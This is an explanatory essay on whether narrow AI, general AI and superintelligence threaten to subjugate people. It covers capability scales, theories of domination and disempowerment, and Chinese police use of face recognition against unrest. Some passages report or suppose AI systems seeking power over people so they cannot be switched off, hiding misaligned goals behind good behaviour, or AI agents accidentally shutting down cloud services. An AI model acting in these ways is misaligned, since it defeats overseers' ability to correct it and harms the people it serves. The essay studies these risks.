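# Narrow AI, General AI and Superintelligence as Threats of Human Subjugation

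## Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising a face or proving a theorem. Some people fear that such systems could subjugate humanity, leaving people under a power they can neither effectively contest nor escape. The fear depends on the kind of system. With a face-recognition system, people mostly fear the police force or ministry that runs it. With a general AI agent, a program that can carry out most kinds of desk work by itself, they fear that rulers and employers will stop needing everyone else. With a superintelligence, they fear that the machine itself will hold power over them.

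Part of the answer is in what the three terms mean, and writers on the subject use them loosely.

### The three levels

Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

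Of the three terms, general AI (AGI) causes the most confusion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AGI with the most competent humans rather than with merely skilled ones. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets a still higher standard for "full" AGI, top expert level on essentially every cognitive task, and remarks that no single human has ever met it. People can therefore agree about what existing machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Aguirre also doubts that "human level" means much, since people differ enormously at any given task and a machine may be far above them at one task and well below them at another.

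The best-known attempt to classify AI systems by capability is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It sorts systems by performance (how good a system is at a task) and generality (how many tasks it can do at that level). The paper's examples, in the right-hand column below, date from 2023 and should be read as a historical record.

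| Performance | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
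| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this cell is superintelligence |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing is people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system qualifies for a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some. Morris and colleagues declined to specify what percentage counts as "most". They expected it to be very high but below 100, because people's abilities also vary across tasks and they still count as generally intelligent.

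Their top cell is easier to reach than Bostrom's definition, because a system slightly better than every individual human at a wide range of tasks would qualify without greatly exceeding anyone. The comparison with individuals also leaves out organized resistance, which matters a good deal for subjugation because people rarely resist a would-be ruler without armies, courts, unions or companies. Aguirre's definition accounts for this by requiring a superintelligence to outperform the combined expertise of humans.

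### Breadth, skill and autonomy

The grid shows that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence differ in both breadth and skill, although people usually talk about them as stages on a single scale. Moving from narrow to general AI adds breadth, while moving from general AI to superintelligence mostly adds skill. The chess engine Stockfish has had superhuman skill for years but is still narrow AI.

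Two columns may also be too few to describe generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. In their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead distinguish five degrees of generality, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered.

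The ladder's more serious fault for this subject is that it omits autonomy, the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction. Morris and colleagues graded autonomy on a separate scale of six levels. At the lowest level, a person does everything without AI. At the next four, the AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, a consultant that contributes when asked, a collaborator on equal terms, and an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance. At the highest level, it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels feasible, but a developer can build an AGI and choose to run it as a consultant.

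Aguirre reinterprets the initials of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. A system can be strong in one or two of these and weak in the rest. He sees the great danger in systems that are strong in all three, because that combination makes humans so effective and would let software replace them wholesale. In March 2025 he thought only humans had this combination.

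The scheme suits Aguirre's argument, since his essay opposes building AGI and favours powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties. He also gives no units for measuring the properties and doesn't say at what point autonomy becomes "high". But the scheme separates cases that the ladder groups together, as three examples show.

Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human but can do nothing else. It has autonomy of a sort, since it chooses every move itself, but only within the game. Aguirre observes that nobody can predict a top chess program's moves, yet it will never do anything except play chess. He treats narrow AI as akin to ordinary software mainly because its makers know the range of things it will do, even when they can't predict the result. With a general system, the range is less predictable too. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, learned to generate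 text and in the process picked up many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

So superhuman skill alone does not threaten anyone's freedom, and a narrow system is not necessarily harmless. Face recognition and chess are in the same column of the grid, but only face recognition gives its owner power over other people, by making it possible to identify anyone in a crowd. Neither the grid nor Aguirre's scheme distinguishes skills by what they can be used for.

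A system that answers any question better than any expert but does nothing else would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which doesn't require a system to act, but not a full AGI under Aguirre's, which requires it to perform its tasks autonomously. Such a system looks much safer than an equally skilled agent, and in one way it is, because it can act on the world only through people. But a person who always follows its advice keeps little more than formal control over decisions. The restriction may also be easy to lift. Aguirre notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by adding software that lets it search, edit files and run programs. Autonomy in such a case depends as much on the set-up, which someone can change in an afternoon, as on the model.

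The third case is a large team of AI agents. Suppose it has a million members, each about as good as a skilled professional and working a hundred times faster than people. Each member is a Competent AGI on the grid of Morris and colleagues, but the grid does not account for numbers or speed, so it is unclear whether the team rates any higher than its members. Bostrom allowed for "collective" superintelligence, in which many separate minds achieve together what none could achieve alone. Aguirre counts speed as well as quality as a form of outperformance. His minimum picture of superintelligence is many AGIs, each better than the top human experts, running at 100 times human speed with excellent coordination. The team of professionals falls short of that because its members are only skilled, but it would still be formidable. For questions of power, it seems right to measure the whole team rather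 than its individual members.

### The systems of December 2026

In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots as Emerging AGI, the lowest general level. That rating is now badly out of date.

METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon". It records how long tasks take skilled humans, gives models the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the horizon on mostly software tasks was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The 27 hours are human working time, and the model may need much less.

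The 27-hour figure is less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. The technology investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He is partly criticizing the extrapolation rather than METR's own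 measurements, but the gap is too large to read "27 hours" as "can replace an employee for three days".

Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, this is because developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but have much more difficulty where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

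AI has produced extraordinary results on problems whose answers can be checked. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the conjecture to a wider family of functions. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both results with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

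*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, presents a test of 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16, averaged 85.8%, and the best single model reached 92.4%. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

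This result supports only limited conclusions, because the test was designed to find weaknesses and includes only questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 got wrong. On the 136 original questions from which the question families were built, individual human raters scored 90.8%, even after questions that fewer than three of four raters could solve were removed. Each rater answered only once, so there is no human consistency figure to compare with the models' 85.8%. More importantly, people and models struggled with different kinds of question. Across the wider pool of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest kinds for people and the hardest for models.

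A system with this profile is surely general in breadth, since it handles a very wide range of tasks, many of which nobody trained it for specifically. Whether it counts as AGI depends on how strictly "most cognitive tasks" is read. The best public models often match or beat a skilled human on tasks with checkable answers, but they don't do so reliably on tasks of judgement and some visual tasks. They can fairly be placed somewhere around Competent AGI, with superhuman ability in some areas and odd weaknesses in others. They are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because weaknesses that large rule out superiority in "virtually all domains". An accepted test might settle whether they count as AGI, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the DeepMind grid, argues that existing benchmarks neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare models robustly with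 people.

The risk of subjugation depends less on whether an AI is labelled narrow, general or superintelligent than on how uneven its abilities are. A machine doesn't need to be good at everything to be dangerous, and Morris and colleagues warned that the order in which it gains skills could matter, for example if it became strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. But small error rates do hold a system back when it has to act on its own over many steps. Aguirre calculates that each step of a 20-step task must be about 97% reliable for the whole task to succeed even half the time. A model searching for a proof can make thousands of false steps because a proof checker rejects them, but an attempt to seize power has no such checker, and a single mistake might expose it.

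### Goals and misalignment

The idea of a machine subjugating people assumes that the machine has a goal. In this literature, a system has a goal if it selects actions that tend towards some outcome, whether or not it has feelings. Aguirre describes three ways a system can acquire a goal. A program that plays Go has the goal of winning because its training rewarded that. A chatbot takes its goal from the user's request. A system may also form goals of its own that relate only very indirectly to its training.

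A system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Makers, users and the public may want different things, and Aguirre describes a range of possibilities, from an obedient system that does what its user says to a "sovereign" one that follows its own aims and constraints but acts broadly in humanity's interest. Between these are systems that mostly obey but refuse to break the law or harm others. A perfectly obedient system controlled by a dictator would be aligned with its user but disastrous for everyone else, so misalignment is only one route to subjugation.

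It is also hard to detect. Aguirre distinguishes behaving as people want from caring about what they want, and compares behaviour without care to an employee who follows every order without any commitment to the organisation. Training works on behaviour, and from outside, a system that cares can look the same as one that only acts as if it does, until its interests diverge from people's.

### The parts of a risk assessment

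Calling one kind of AI more threatening than another involves judging how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, whether people could reverse it, and who would cause it. These judgements don't always support the same ranking.

The three levels differ most clearly in who causes the harm. Morris and colleagues expected the risks of every kind of narrow AI, and of general AI below the Expert level, to come mainly from what humans do with the system. They tied misalignment and concentration of power to full autonomy, which they expected to become workable only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. They allowed for exceptions, since a system with uneven abilities may be good enough to act alone in the areas where it is strong. The coding agents of 2026 look like such an exception, and if they are, the risks of autonomy can arrive before AI excels across most tasks. With superintelligence,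 either a person or the machine could cause the harm. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could place itself above all other states, and that a superintelligence outside anyone's control "might itself become the hierarch".

Reversibility is easy to confuse with severity. A mild regime that nobody can ever remove can do more harm in total than a brutal one that falls after ten years. Suppose that one danger has a 10% chance of subjecting a country for ten years, and another has a 0.1% chance of subjecting it for a thousand. Each amounts to one expected year of subjection (0.1 × 10 and 0.001 × 1,000), although the first is a hundred times more likely. People who think a superintelligent ruler is improbable can therefore still rank it as the greatest threat.

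That ranking depends heavily on the smaller probability. If that probability is really 0.01%, then by the same calculation the second danger shrinks to a tenth of the first. Researchers can study how governments have used existing narrow AI, but no superintelligence has ever existed, so any figure for what one would do has to come from argument and extrapolation.

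## What it means for people to be subjugated

Writers on AI warn of domination, disempowerment and loss of control, which are different conditions. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a precise account of domination in *Republicanism* (1997), which revived the ancient Roman idea that a free person is someone without a master. He defines one agent as dominating another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Pettit treats "dominates" and "subjugates" as synonyms, and in *Freedom as Antipower* he describes freedom as incompatible with subjugation or with living at someone's mercy.

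The wider sense of subjugation, being under a power that people can neither contest nor escape, covers more of the fears about AI. Pettit's definition doesn't mention escape, and it requires the power to belong to an agent, which a machine may not be.

### Interference, arbitrariness and choice

According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), an agent interferes in a choice if it removes, replaces or misrepresents an option, or credibly threatens to do so. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), running over someone's bicycle removes the option of riding it, slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair, and persuading a credulous owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents it. Software can interfere in these ways without a body, by rejecting an application, adding a penalty or giving false information.

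The capacity to interfere arbitrarily in people's lives is enough to subjugate them, whether or not anyone uses it. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Pettit recalled the Roman image of a slave whose master is so kindly and gullible that the slave can do almost anything. The slave is still unfree because he has a master. A modern example is an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out about politics but lets her speak at election time. She can speak only because her boss permits it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Bales draws a related distinction for AI between potential domination, which is the mere capacity to interfere arbitrarily, and active domination, which is the exercise of that capacity.

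An existing agent dominates people if it has the capacity to interfere with them should it choose to. If such an agent might only exist in the future, people face a risk of domination, which should worry them in proportion to its probability. A government with a working face-recognition network may therefore already dominate its citizens, while a superintelligence that nobody has built dominates no one. Pettit applies the same test to groups. Strangers who could in theory gang up on someone don't dominate him, but the hostile customers of a café do if each knows that the others would back an attack. Presumably many AI agents, each too weak to threaten anyone alone, would begin to dominate people once they could count on one another in this way.

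Critics object that the definition makes domination too common. It would cover a gentle giant who could hurt his neighbours and a loving carer who could harm a patient. One reply is that laws and social sanctions stop most such people from interfering with impunity, but this answers only part of the objection. The political scientist Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but only ever attacks black children. It seems wrong to say that the white children are in the same situation as the black children. Potential domination is best understood as one wrong, and active domination as a further wrong.

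"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, so a ruler with excellent reasons for every decision can still hold arbitrary power. In 1997 Pettit argued that power stops being arbitrary when the people it affects can effectively challenge decisions that ignore their interests or opinions. He now prefers the term "uncontrolled power". *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) lists the conditions under which Pettit considers an official's discretion unobjectionable. People must be able to contest the decision, and courts must be able to punish abuse. The official must deserve trust by local standards. Citizens must have equal influence over the laws that bind the official, and those laws must rest on reasons everyone can accept. People could hardly contest an AI system's decision if their appeals went back to the same system and nobody could overrule it.

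The political theorist Frank Lovett once argued for a weaker test, on which publicly known and reliably enforced rules are enough to prevent domination, even if the people living under them had no say. By that standard, apartheid might have stopped being domination if officials had followed its rules strictly, though it would still have been oppressive. This matters for machines because software can be very good at applying rules consistently. A system that applied published rules to everyone without exception, and that nobody subject to it could amend, would pass Lovett's early test and fail Pettit's. Pettit's seems the better test of subjugation, because people who can predict exactly how a power will treat them are still subject to it, even though being able to plan around it is a real gain.

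The last part of the definition concerns which choices count. Someone who takes the last free seat in a café interferes with the other customers but does not subjugate them. Pettit distinguishes dominating a person from dominating a single choice. In his account, a person is dominated only when someone has power over their basic liberties, such as managing their own affairs, communicating, moving house and making contracts. He suggests that people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He accepts that the list of basic liberties changes with technology. Access to an AI system might belong on the list if nobody could bank or find work without it.

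### Power-over and power-to

Much writing about AI uses "power" ambiguously. It can mean power-over, the ability to make others act as they otherwise would not, or power-to, the ability to achieve things. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) adds that an agent can exercise power-over by affecting people's prospects directly, changing their options, or shaping their beliefs and desires. He measures power-over by how strongly it affects someone, how much of that person's life it covers, and how many people it reaches. Someone who could shift every voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent would have little power over any one voter but a great deal over the electorate.

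Bales uses the distinction to separate three ways in which AI could disempower people:

- **Domination** is illegitimate power-over. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he suggests that it has to do with whether the holder can ignore the interests of those subject to it.
- **Incapacitation** is a loss of power-to, specifically of the ability to build a good daily life with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful activity.
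- **Disenfranchisement** happens to humanity as a whole, when it loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth might live well and govern themselves, yet humanity would have a say in almost nothing that happened in the galaxy. Bales accepts that some would refuse to call this disempowerment, and they have a point, since humans don't direct the rest of the galaxy now.

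If one human dictator ran the world with the help of AI, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be in control, but everyone else would be dominated. A forecast that humanity will keep its influence over the future therefore does not imply that most people will be free.

The same distinction shows that one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and so become able to do more, but the patients can do more as well. Domination does take power from someone else, since nobody can dominate without dominating someone. The argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it confuses these two meanings of power. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, which is a claim about power-to.

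Bales repairs it in two ways. In one, an AI system seeks power over people as a means to its ends, so that they work for it or can't switch it off, though he thinks this incentive may exist only in a middle range of capability. In the other, people suffer from the way the system acquires or uses its power-to, even though it never tries to command anyone. Not every gain in power-to harms people, since a system that invents a better mining technique may leave everyone with more metal, but a system that takes over farmland leaves people with less food.

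How far an AI would go in seeking resources depends on whether it has what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A trading program that must advise on a single trade within a minute needs few resources. A program whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

Growth in what machines can do is not by itself evidence that people are losing power. The argument needs further premises about the machines' goals and what they would have to take from people to achieve them. Bales judged in 2024 that the case for the most extreme premises was speculative, but he thought the case for expecting human disempowerment would be relatively strong if AI systems were far more capable than humans, had broad goals and sought power without limit.

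### Losing control without gaining a master

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what people can do rather than on what machines do to them. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Reaching the goal must require some action, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise, and success must not come from luck, so winning a fair lottery isn't control either. An individual, a company or humanity as a whole can have control, and control can be lost at one level but kept at another. To be in control, each must be able to set and revise its goals, sense what is happening and respond, cope with disturbances, and keep its parts from working against one another.

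On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and the AI involved need not be superintelligent or want anything. Courts that receive large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence become less able to establish facts, even though the judges are still human. Chin and colleagues also cite AI agents that inadvertently shut down Amazon's cloud services while working on the code, which disrupted communications around the world. People who rely on AI for a long time may become less able to make their own decisions.

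Loss of control is therefore a much broader concept than subjugation. A court overwhelmed by forgeries is in serious trouble, but it isn't under anyone's power. Someone can also be subjugated and still arguably be in control. The Roman slave with the gullible master is still a slave, but he sets goals and usually achieves them, so he might count as being in control, depending on how strictly one reads "reliably", which Chin and colleagues leave to the context. Statistics on how often people get what they want can't show whether they need someone's permission to get it.

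*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, uses another concept, "situational disempowerment", in which an exchange with an assistant leaves someone with a distorted picture of the world, or judging or acting against their own values. An assistant that substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if the aim is to help. Losing a skill doesn't count unless it has one of these effects. So an accountant who can no longer do sums unaided may have lost some control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, without being situationally disempowered. Neither condition is subjugation as long as the accountant can stop using the assistant.

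### Dependence, inequality and extinction

People can depend on something without being subjugated by it, as everybody depends on farmers, power stations and the weather. Pettit writes of "independency" rather than independence because the freedom he means doesn't require self-sufficiency, only that people don't depend on another's will. A city that would starve without AI-run logistics is dependent and probably fragile, but its citizens are at nobody's mercy if they can replace both the operator and the software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar line for the worst case, permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence, temporary delegation and a finite interruption of control don't meet that definition.

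Dependence makes domination easier, since whoever controls something that others can't do without can set the terms. Maas goes further in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* and argues that some seemingly innocent AI systems already dominate the citizens of digital societies, whose basic liberties increasingly depend on them. But dependence alone isn't enough for domination, because someone must also hold unchecked power over the systems or through them. How easily people can leave also matters. A worker who could easily get an equally good job has little to fear from a capricious boss, and Lovett's earlier theory included how much people would lose by leaving in its definition of domination.

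Inequality doesn't always involve domination. A billionaire with no means of interfering in a neighbour's life doesn't dominate the neighbour. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt argues that domination can even exist between equals, such as two perfectly matched gunslingers in a lawless place, either of whom could kill the other. Others reply that this isn't domination, because the real wrong in slavery and tyranny is unequal status.

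The philosopher Niko Kolodny takes the related view that only natural persons can stand above or below one another. If he is right, an AI system could rule people without making them its inferiors. They would surely still have a complaint, but it would be about the system's power over them rather than their rank.

Extinction would end subjugation, because the dead have no choices for anyone to interfere with. But Bales notes that the two dangers are linked, because extinction becomes more likely if AI systems that don't care about people take over civilisation's decisions from people who want humanity to survive. Preventing extinction would not be enough to prevent subjugation, since a ruler that needs its subjects, or is fond of them, may keep them alive indefinitely.

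### The same notions applied to five cases

The table applies these notions to five cases.

| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement of humanity | Control over one's goals | Subjugation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slave of a kind owner | Yes, potential | Not while the kindness lasts | No | A good deal, at the owner's pleasure | Yes |
| A team under an honourable coach | No, if players can object and leave | No | No | Yes | No |
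| A well-paid employee of an AI-run firm | Depends on the law and on other jobs | No | Not from this alone | Mostly | Only if she can neither contest decisions nor leave |
| People who live safely in a reserve run by AI | Yes, if only the keeper's goodwill protects them | Perhaps not | Yes, if all humanity lives there | Inside the reserve | Yes, on the same condition as domination |
| A population that has died out | No | Nobody is left to suffer it | Yes, if it was all of humanity | None | No |

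Bales takes the example of the coach from the philosopher Amy Allen. The coach decides on training and positions, but with the team's consent and for the players' good. The players must be able to withdraw that consent. If they had agreed once and could never leave or object again, only the coach's good character would protect them, and they would be in the slave's position.

Employment by AI is the hardest case. Bales points out that AI systems could grow rich and hire people to work for them, which need not make those people's daily lives worse and might improve them. He mentions two standards for judging such power. Under the stricter one, which he leans towards, power over someone is domination unless its holder exercises it for that person's benefit, so a firm whose AI hires people purely for its own ends would dominate them. Under the other, power is not domination if the person does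 in fact benefit, so good pay might be enough to rule it out.

Pettit's test gives a third answer because it depends on whether anyone can check the firm, which neither the motive nor the pay settles. If she is protected by labour laws and courts and has plenty of other employers to choose from, she may be as free as most employees today. If AI-run firms owned nearly everything and the courts could not restrain them, she would be subjugated even with the same salary and the same machine as her boss.

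A single check on the power of AI systems can make a large difference to people's security. In one version of his galaxy story, Bales supposes that humans keep weapons so destructive that attacking Earth isn't worth the risk, even to AI systems that care nothing for people. Those people would have lost their say over the wider civilisation, but they would not live at its mercy. Without the weapons, or some other means of resistance, an equally comfortable population would survive only because the AI systems allowed it to.

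### Who the subjugator is

People can be subjugated by a dictator who uses AI to watch and punish them, or by an AI system that issues its own orders, which no human can overrule. Lazar's rough test for telling these cases apart is that something very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. When a program merely applies fixed rules, whoever put it in place holds the power. But a system may hold power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for its operators to control.

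Lazar considers the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, likewise describe certain advanced systems as centres of power in their own right, no longer solely the instruments of institutions. This seems premature for chatbots, because Lazar himself observes that OpenAI uses its models' refusals to govern what users can do, which means the company holds the power. Much depends on whether "effective control" means control over each reply or the ability to change or stop the system. The ability to stop it looks more relevant to subjugation, since people can at least try to contest the system's power through a human institution that could end it.

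A dictator who rules through AI could also end up ruled by it, along with his subjects, who would notice no difference. He may no longer be able to tell whether the system carries out his orders, or he may not dare to switch it off because his police can't function without it.

Sparks and Jayaram deny that ordinary automated systems can dominate anyone. On Pettit's account, a dominator must be an agent that can interfere intentionally, and these systems have no will or intentions. Handing an official's discretion to software could therefore make people freer, because they would no longer have to flatter the official or worry about the official's mood. Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm can transmit somebody else's will, as when a bank's loan program encodes the bank's interests. They want public systems to be accountable to citizens, as good laws are. They make an exception in a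 footnote for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a prospect they considered remote in 2022.

That exception may now be broad. Pettit describes an agent as a system that can generally achieve some goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He even includes teams that only choose among ready-made plans, such as lifeguards on a beach, who would dominate the bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim. This description doesn't require consciousness, and an AI agent that works around unexpected obstacles to finish a task seems to fit it.

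Pettit adds that a dominator must know about its power, because an agent unaware of its means can't use them at will. For a machine, knowing about its power presumably means representing what it could do to people.

Some systems have no will even in this thin sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, algorithms in some warehouses assign work and respond to missed targets by cutting workers' hours or dismissing them, and the workers typically have no way to contest this. Pettit would look for the agent behind the software, most obviously the firm, and treat the algorithm as a means of domination rather than its source. But if the programmers have left and nobody at the firm understands the system well enough to change it, the workers have no master in Pettit's sense, unless the firm could still switch the system off. Other philosophers, including Dorothea Gädeke, hold that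 social structures can dominate people even when no particular person does.

Whichever side is right about the word, these workers live under a power they can't contest, and if every employer uses similar software, they can't escape it either. That is subjugation in the wider sense, even though no one intends it. The workers still have somewhere to take their complaint. Pettit points out that even when an injustice has no offender, someone, usually the state, can be in a position to put it right.

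## Narrow AI as a tool of domination

Many people worry least about narrow AI because a narrow system has no aims beyond its task and can't act outside it. A warehouse algorithm that cuts workers' hours, for example, isn't trying to control them. They argue that if narrow AI is used to subjugate people, other people are using it as a tool, and those people can be fought by ordinary means such as lawsuits, votes, protests, strikes and boycotts.

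Morris and colleagues similarly expect the risks of narrow AI to come mainly from its users. The premises about aims and tasks are close to true, though they prove less than they seem to. The claim about ordinary means is much weaker, because governments sometimes buy narrow AI to counter those means.

### Harm without aims

A narrow AI system, such as a face-recognition program, can do harm without having any ambitions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard analysis method from safety-critical engineering to AI, and points out that a system as a whole can be dangerous even when every AI component works exactly as its developers trained it to. In a hypothetical benefits office, one program flags suspicious claims, a second suspends payment on any flagged claim, and clerks answer complaints by checking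 that the flag is still there. An honest claimant who was wrongly flagged could not get the payment restored, even though each part did its job.

A narrow system can affect a great many people even though it can't act outside its task. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes an August 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-east China, ordered a face-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people. Lazar measures power partly by how many people it reaches and how deeply it affects their lives. A system like this has reach from the start, and the depth of its effect depends on what the police do with a match.

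### Face recognition and protest in China

The same study has the best quantitative evidence that narrow AI helps a government control people. Beraja and colleagues used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from face-recognition companies.

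When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 of a contract, against an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests the police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

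Whether the purchases worked is harder to establish. Police buy AI where they have had trouble, so the places with the most AI may well have the most protest, and a simple comparison would make the technology look useless. Beraja and colleagues got round this with the weather. People are more likely to take to the streets in some conditions than in others, and a local police force doesn't control the thunder. A statistical procedure picked out, from 18 weather measures, the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. The researchers then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. Leaving out the controls, their model is:

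unrest = a × (AI stock) + b × (weather) + c × (weather × AI stock)

If AI suppresses unrest, c should be negative, meaning that favourable weather has a smaller effect on unrest where the police have bought more AI. With every quantity in standard deviations, the estimates were 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c. The weather effect was therefore 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI and 0.69, a quarter lower, in one with a stock one standard deviation above average. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, presumably because somebody still has to watch the footage.

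The estimate of "a quarter" is less certain than it sounds. In two of the four versions of the analysis, c is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold. As a check, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found a much smaller effect of −0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This supports their interpretation because it suggests that well-run, technology-minded local governments don't explain the result. But the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, according to a rough calculation that treats them as independent.

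The design has limits, too. It covers only unrest that the weather can encourage or prevent, and people with a graver grievance might protest regardless. It also relies on news reports in a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors mostly allow reports of local unrest, and that the patterns were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They don't claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

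Even a modest effect is a problem for the standard assessment, because protest is one of the ordinary ways people are supposed to fight back. Police who can identify people in a crowd by their faces weaken this check on their own power. They may not need to arrest many people, since some will stay at home once they know the cameras can identify them.

The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after its first contract with a police force in an area of recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for ordinary commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, so a government that buys AI to control its own population may end up supplying better tools to others.

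### Surveillance of a minority in Xinjiang

The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang. This region of north-west China is home to the Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and its authorities have run one of the best-documented systems of surveillance against a minority, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined the code of a phone app that connected police officers to the platform.

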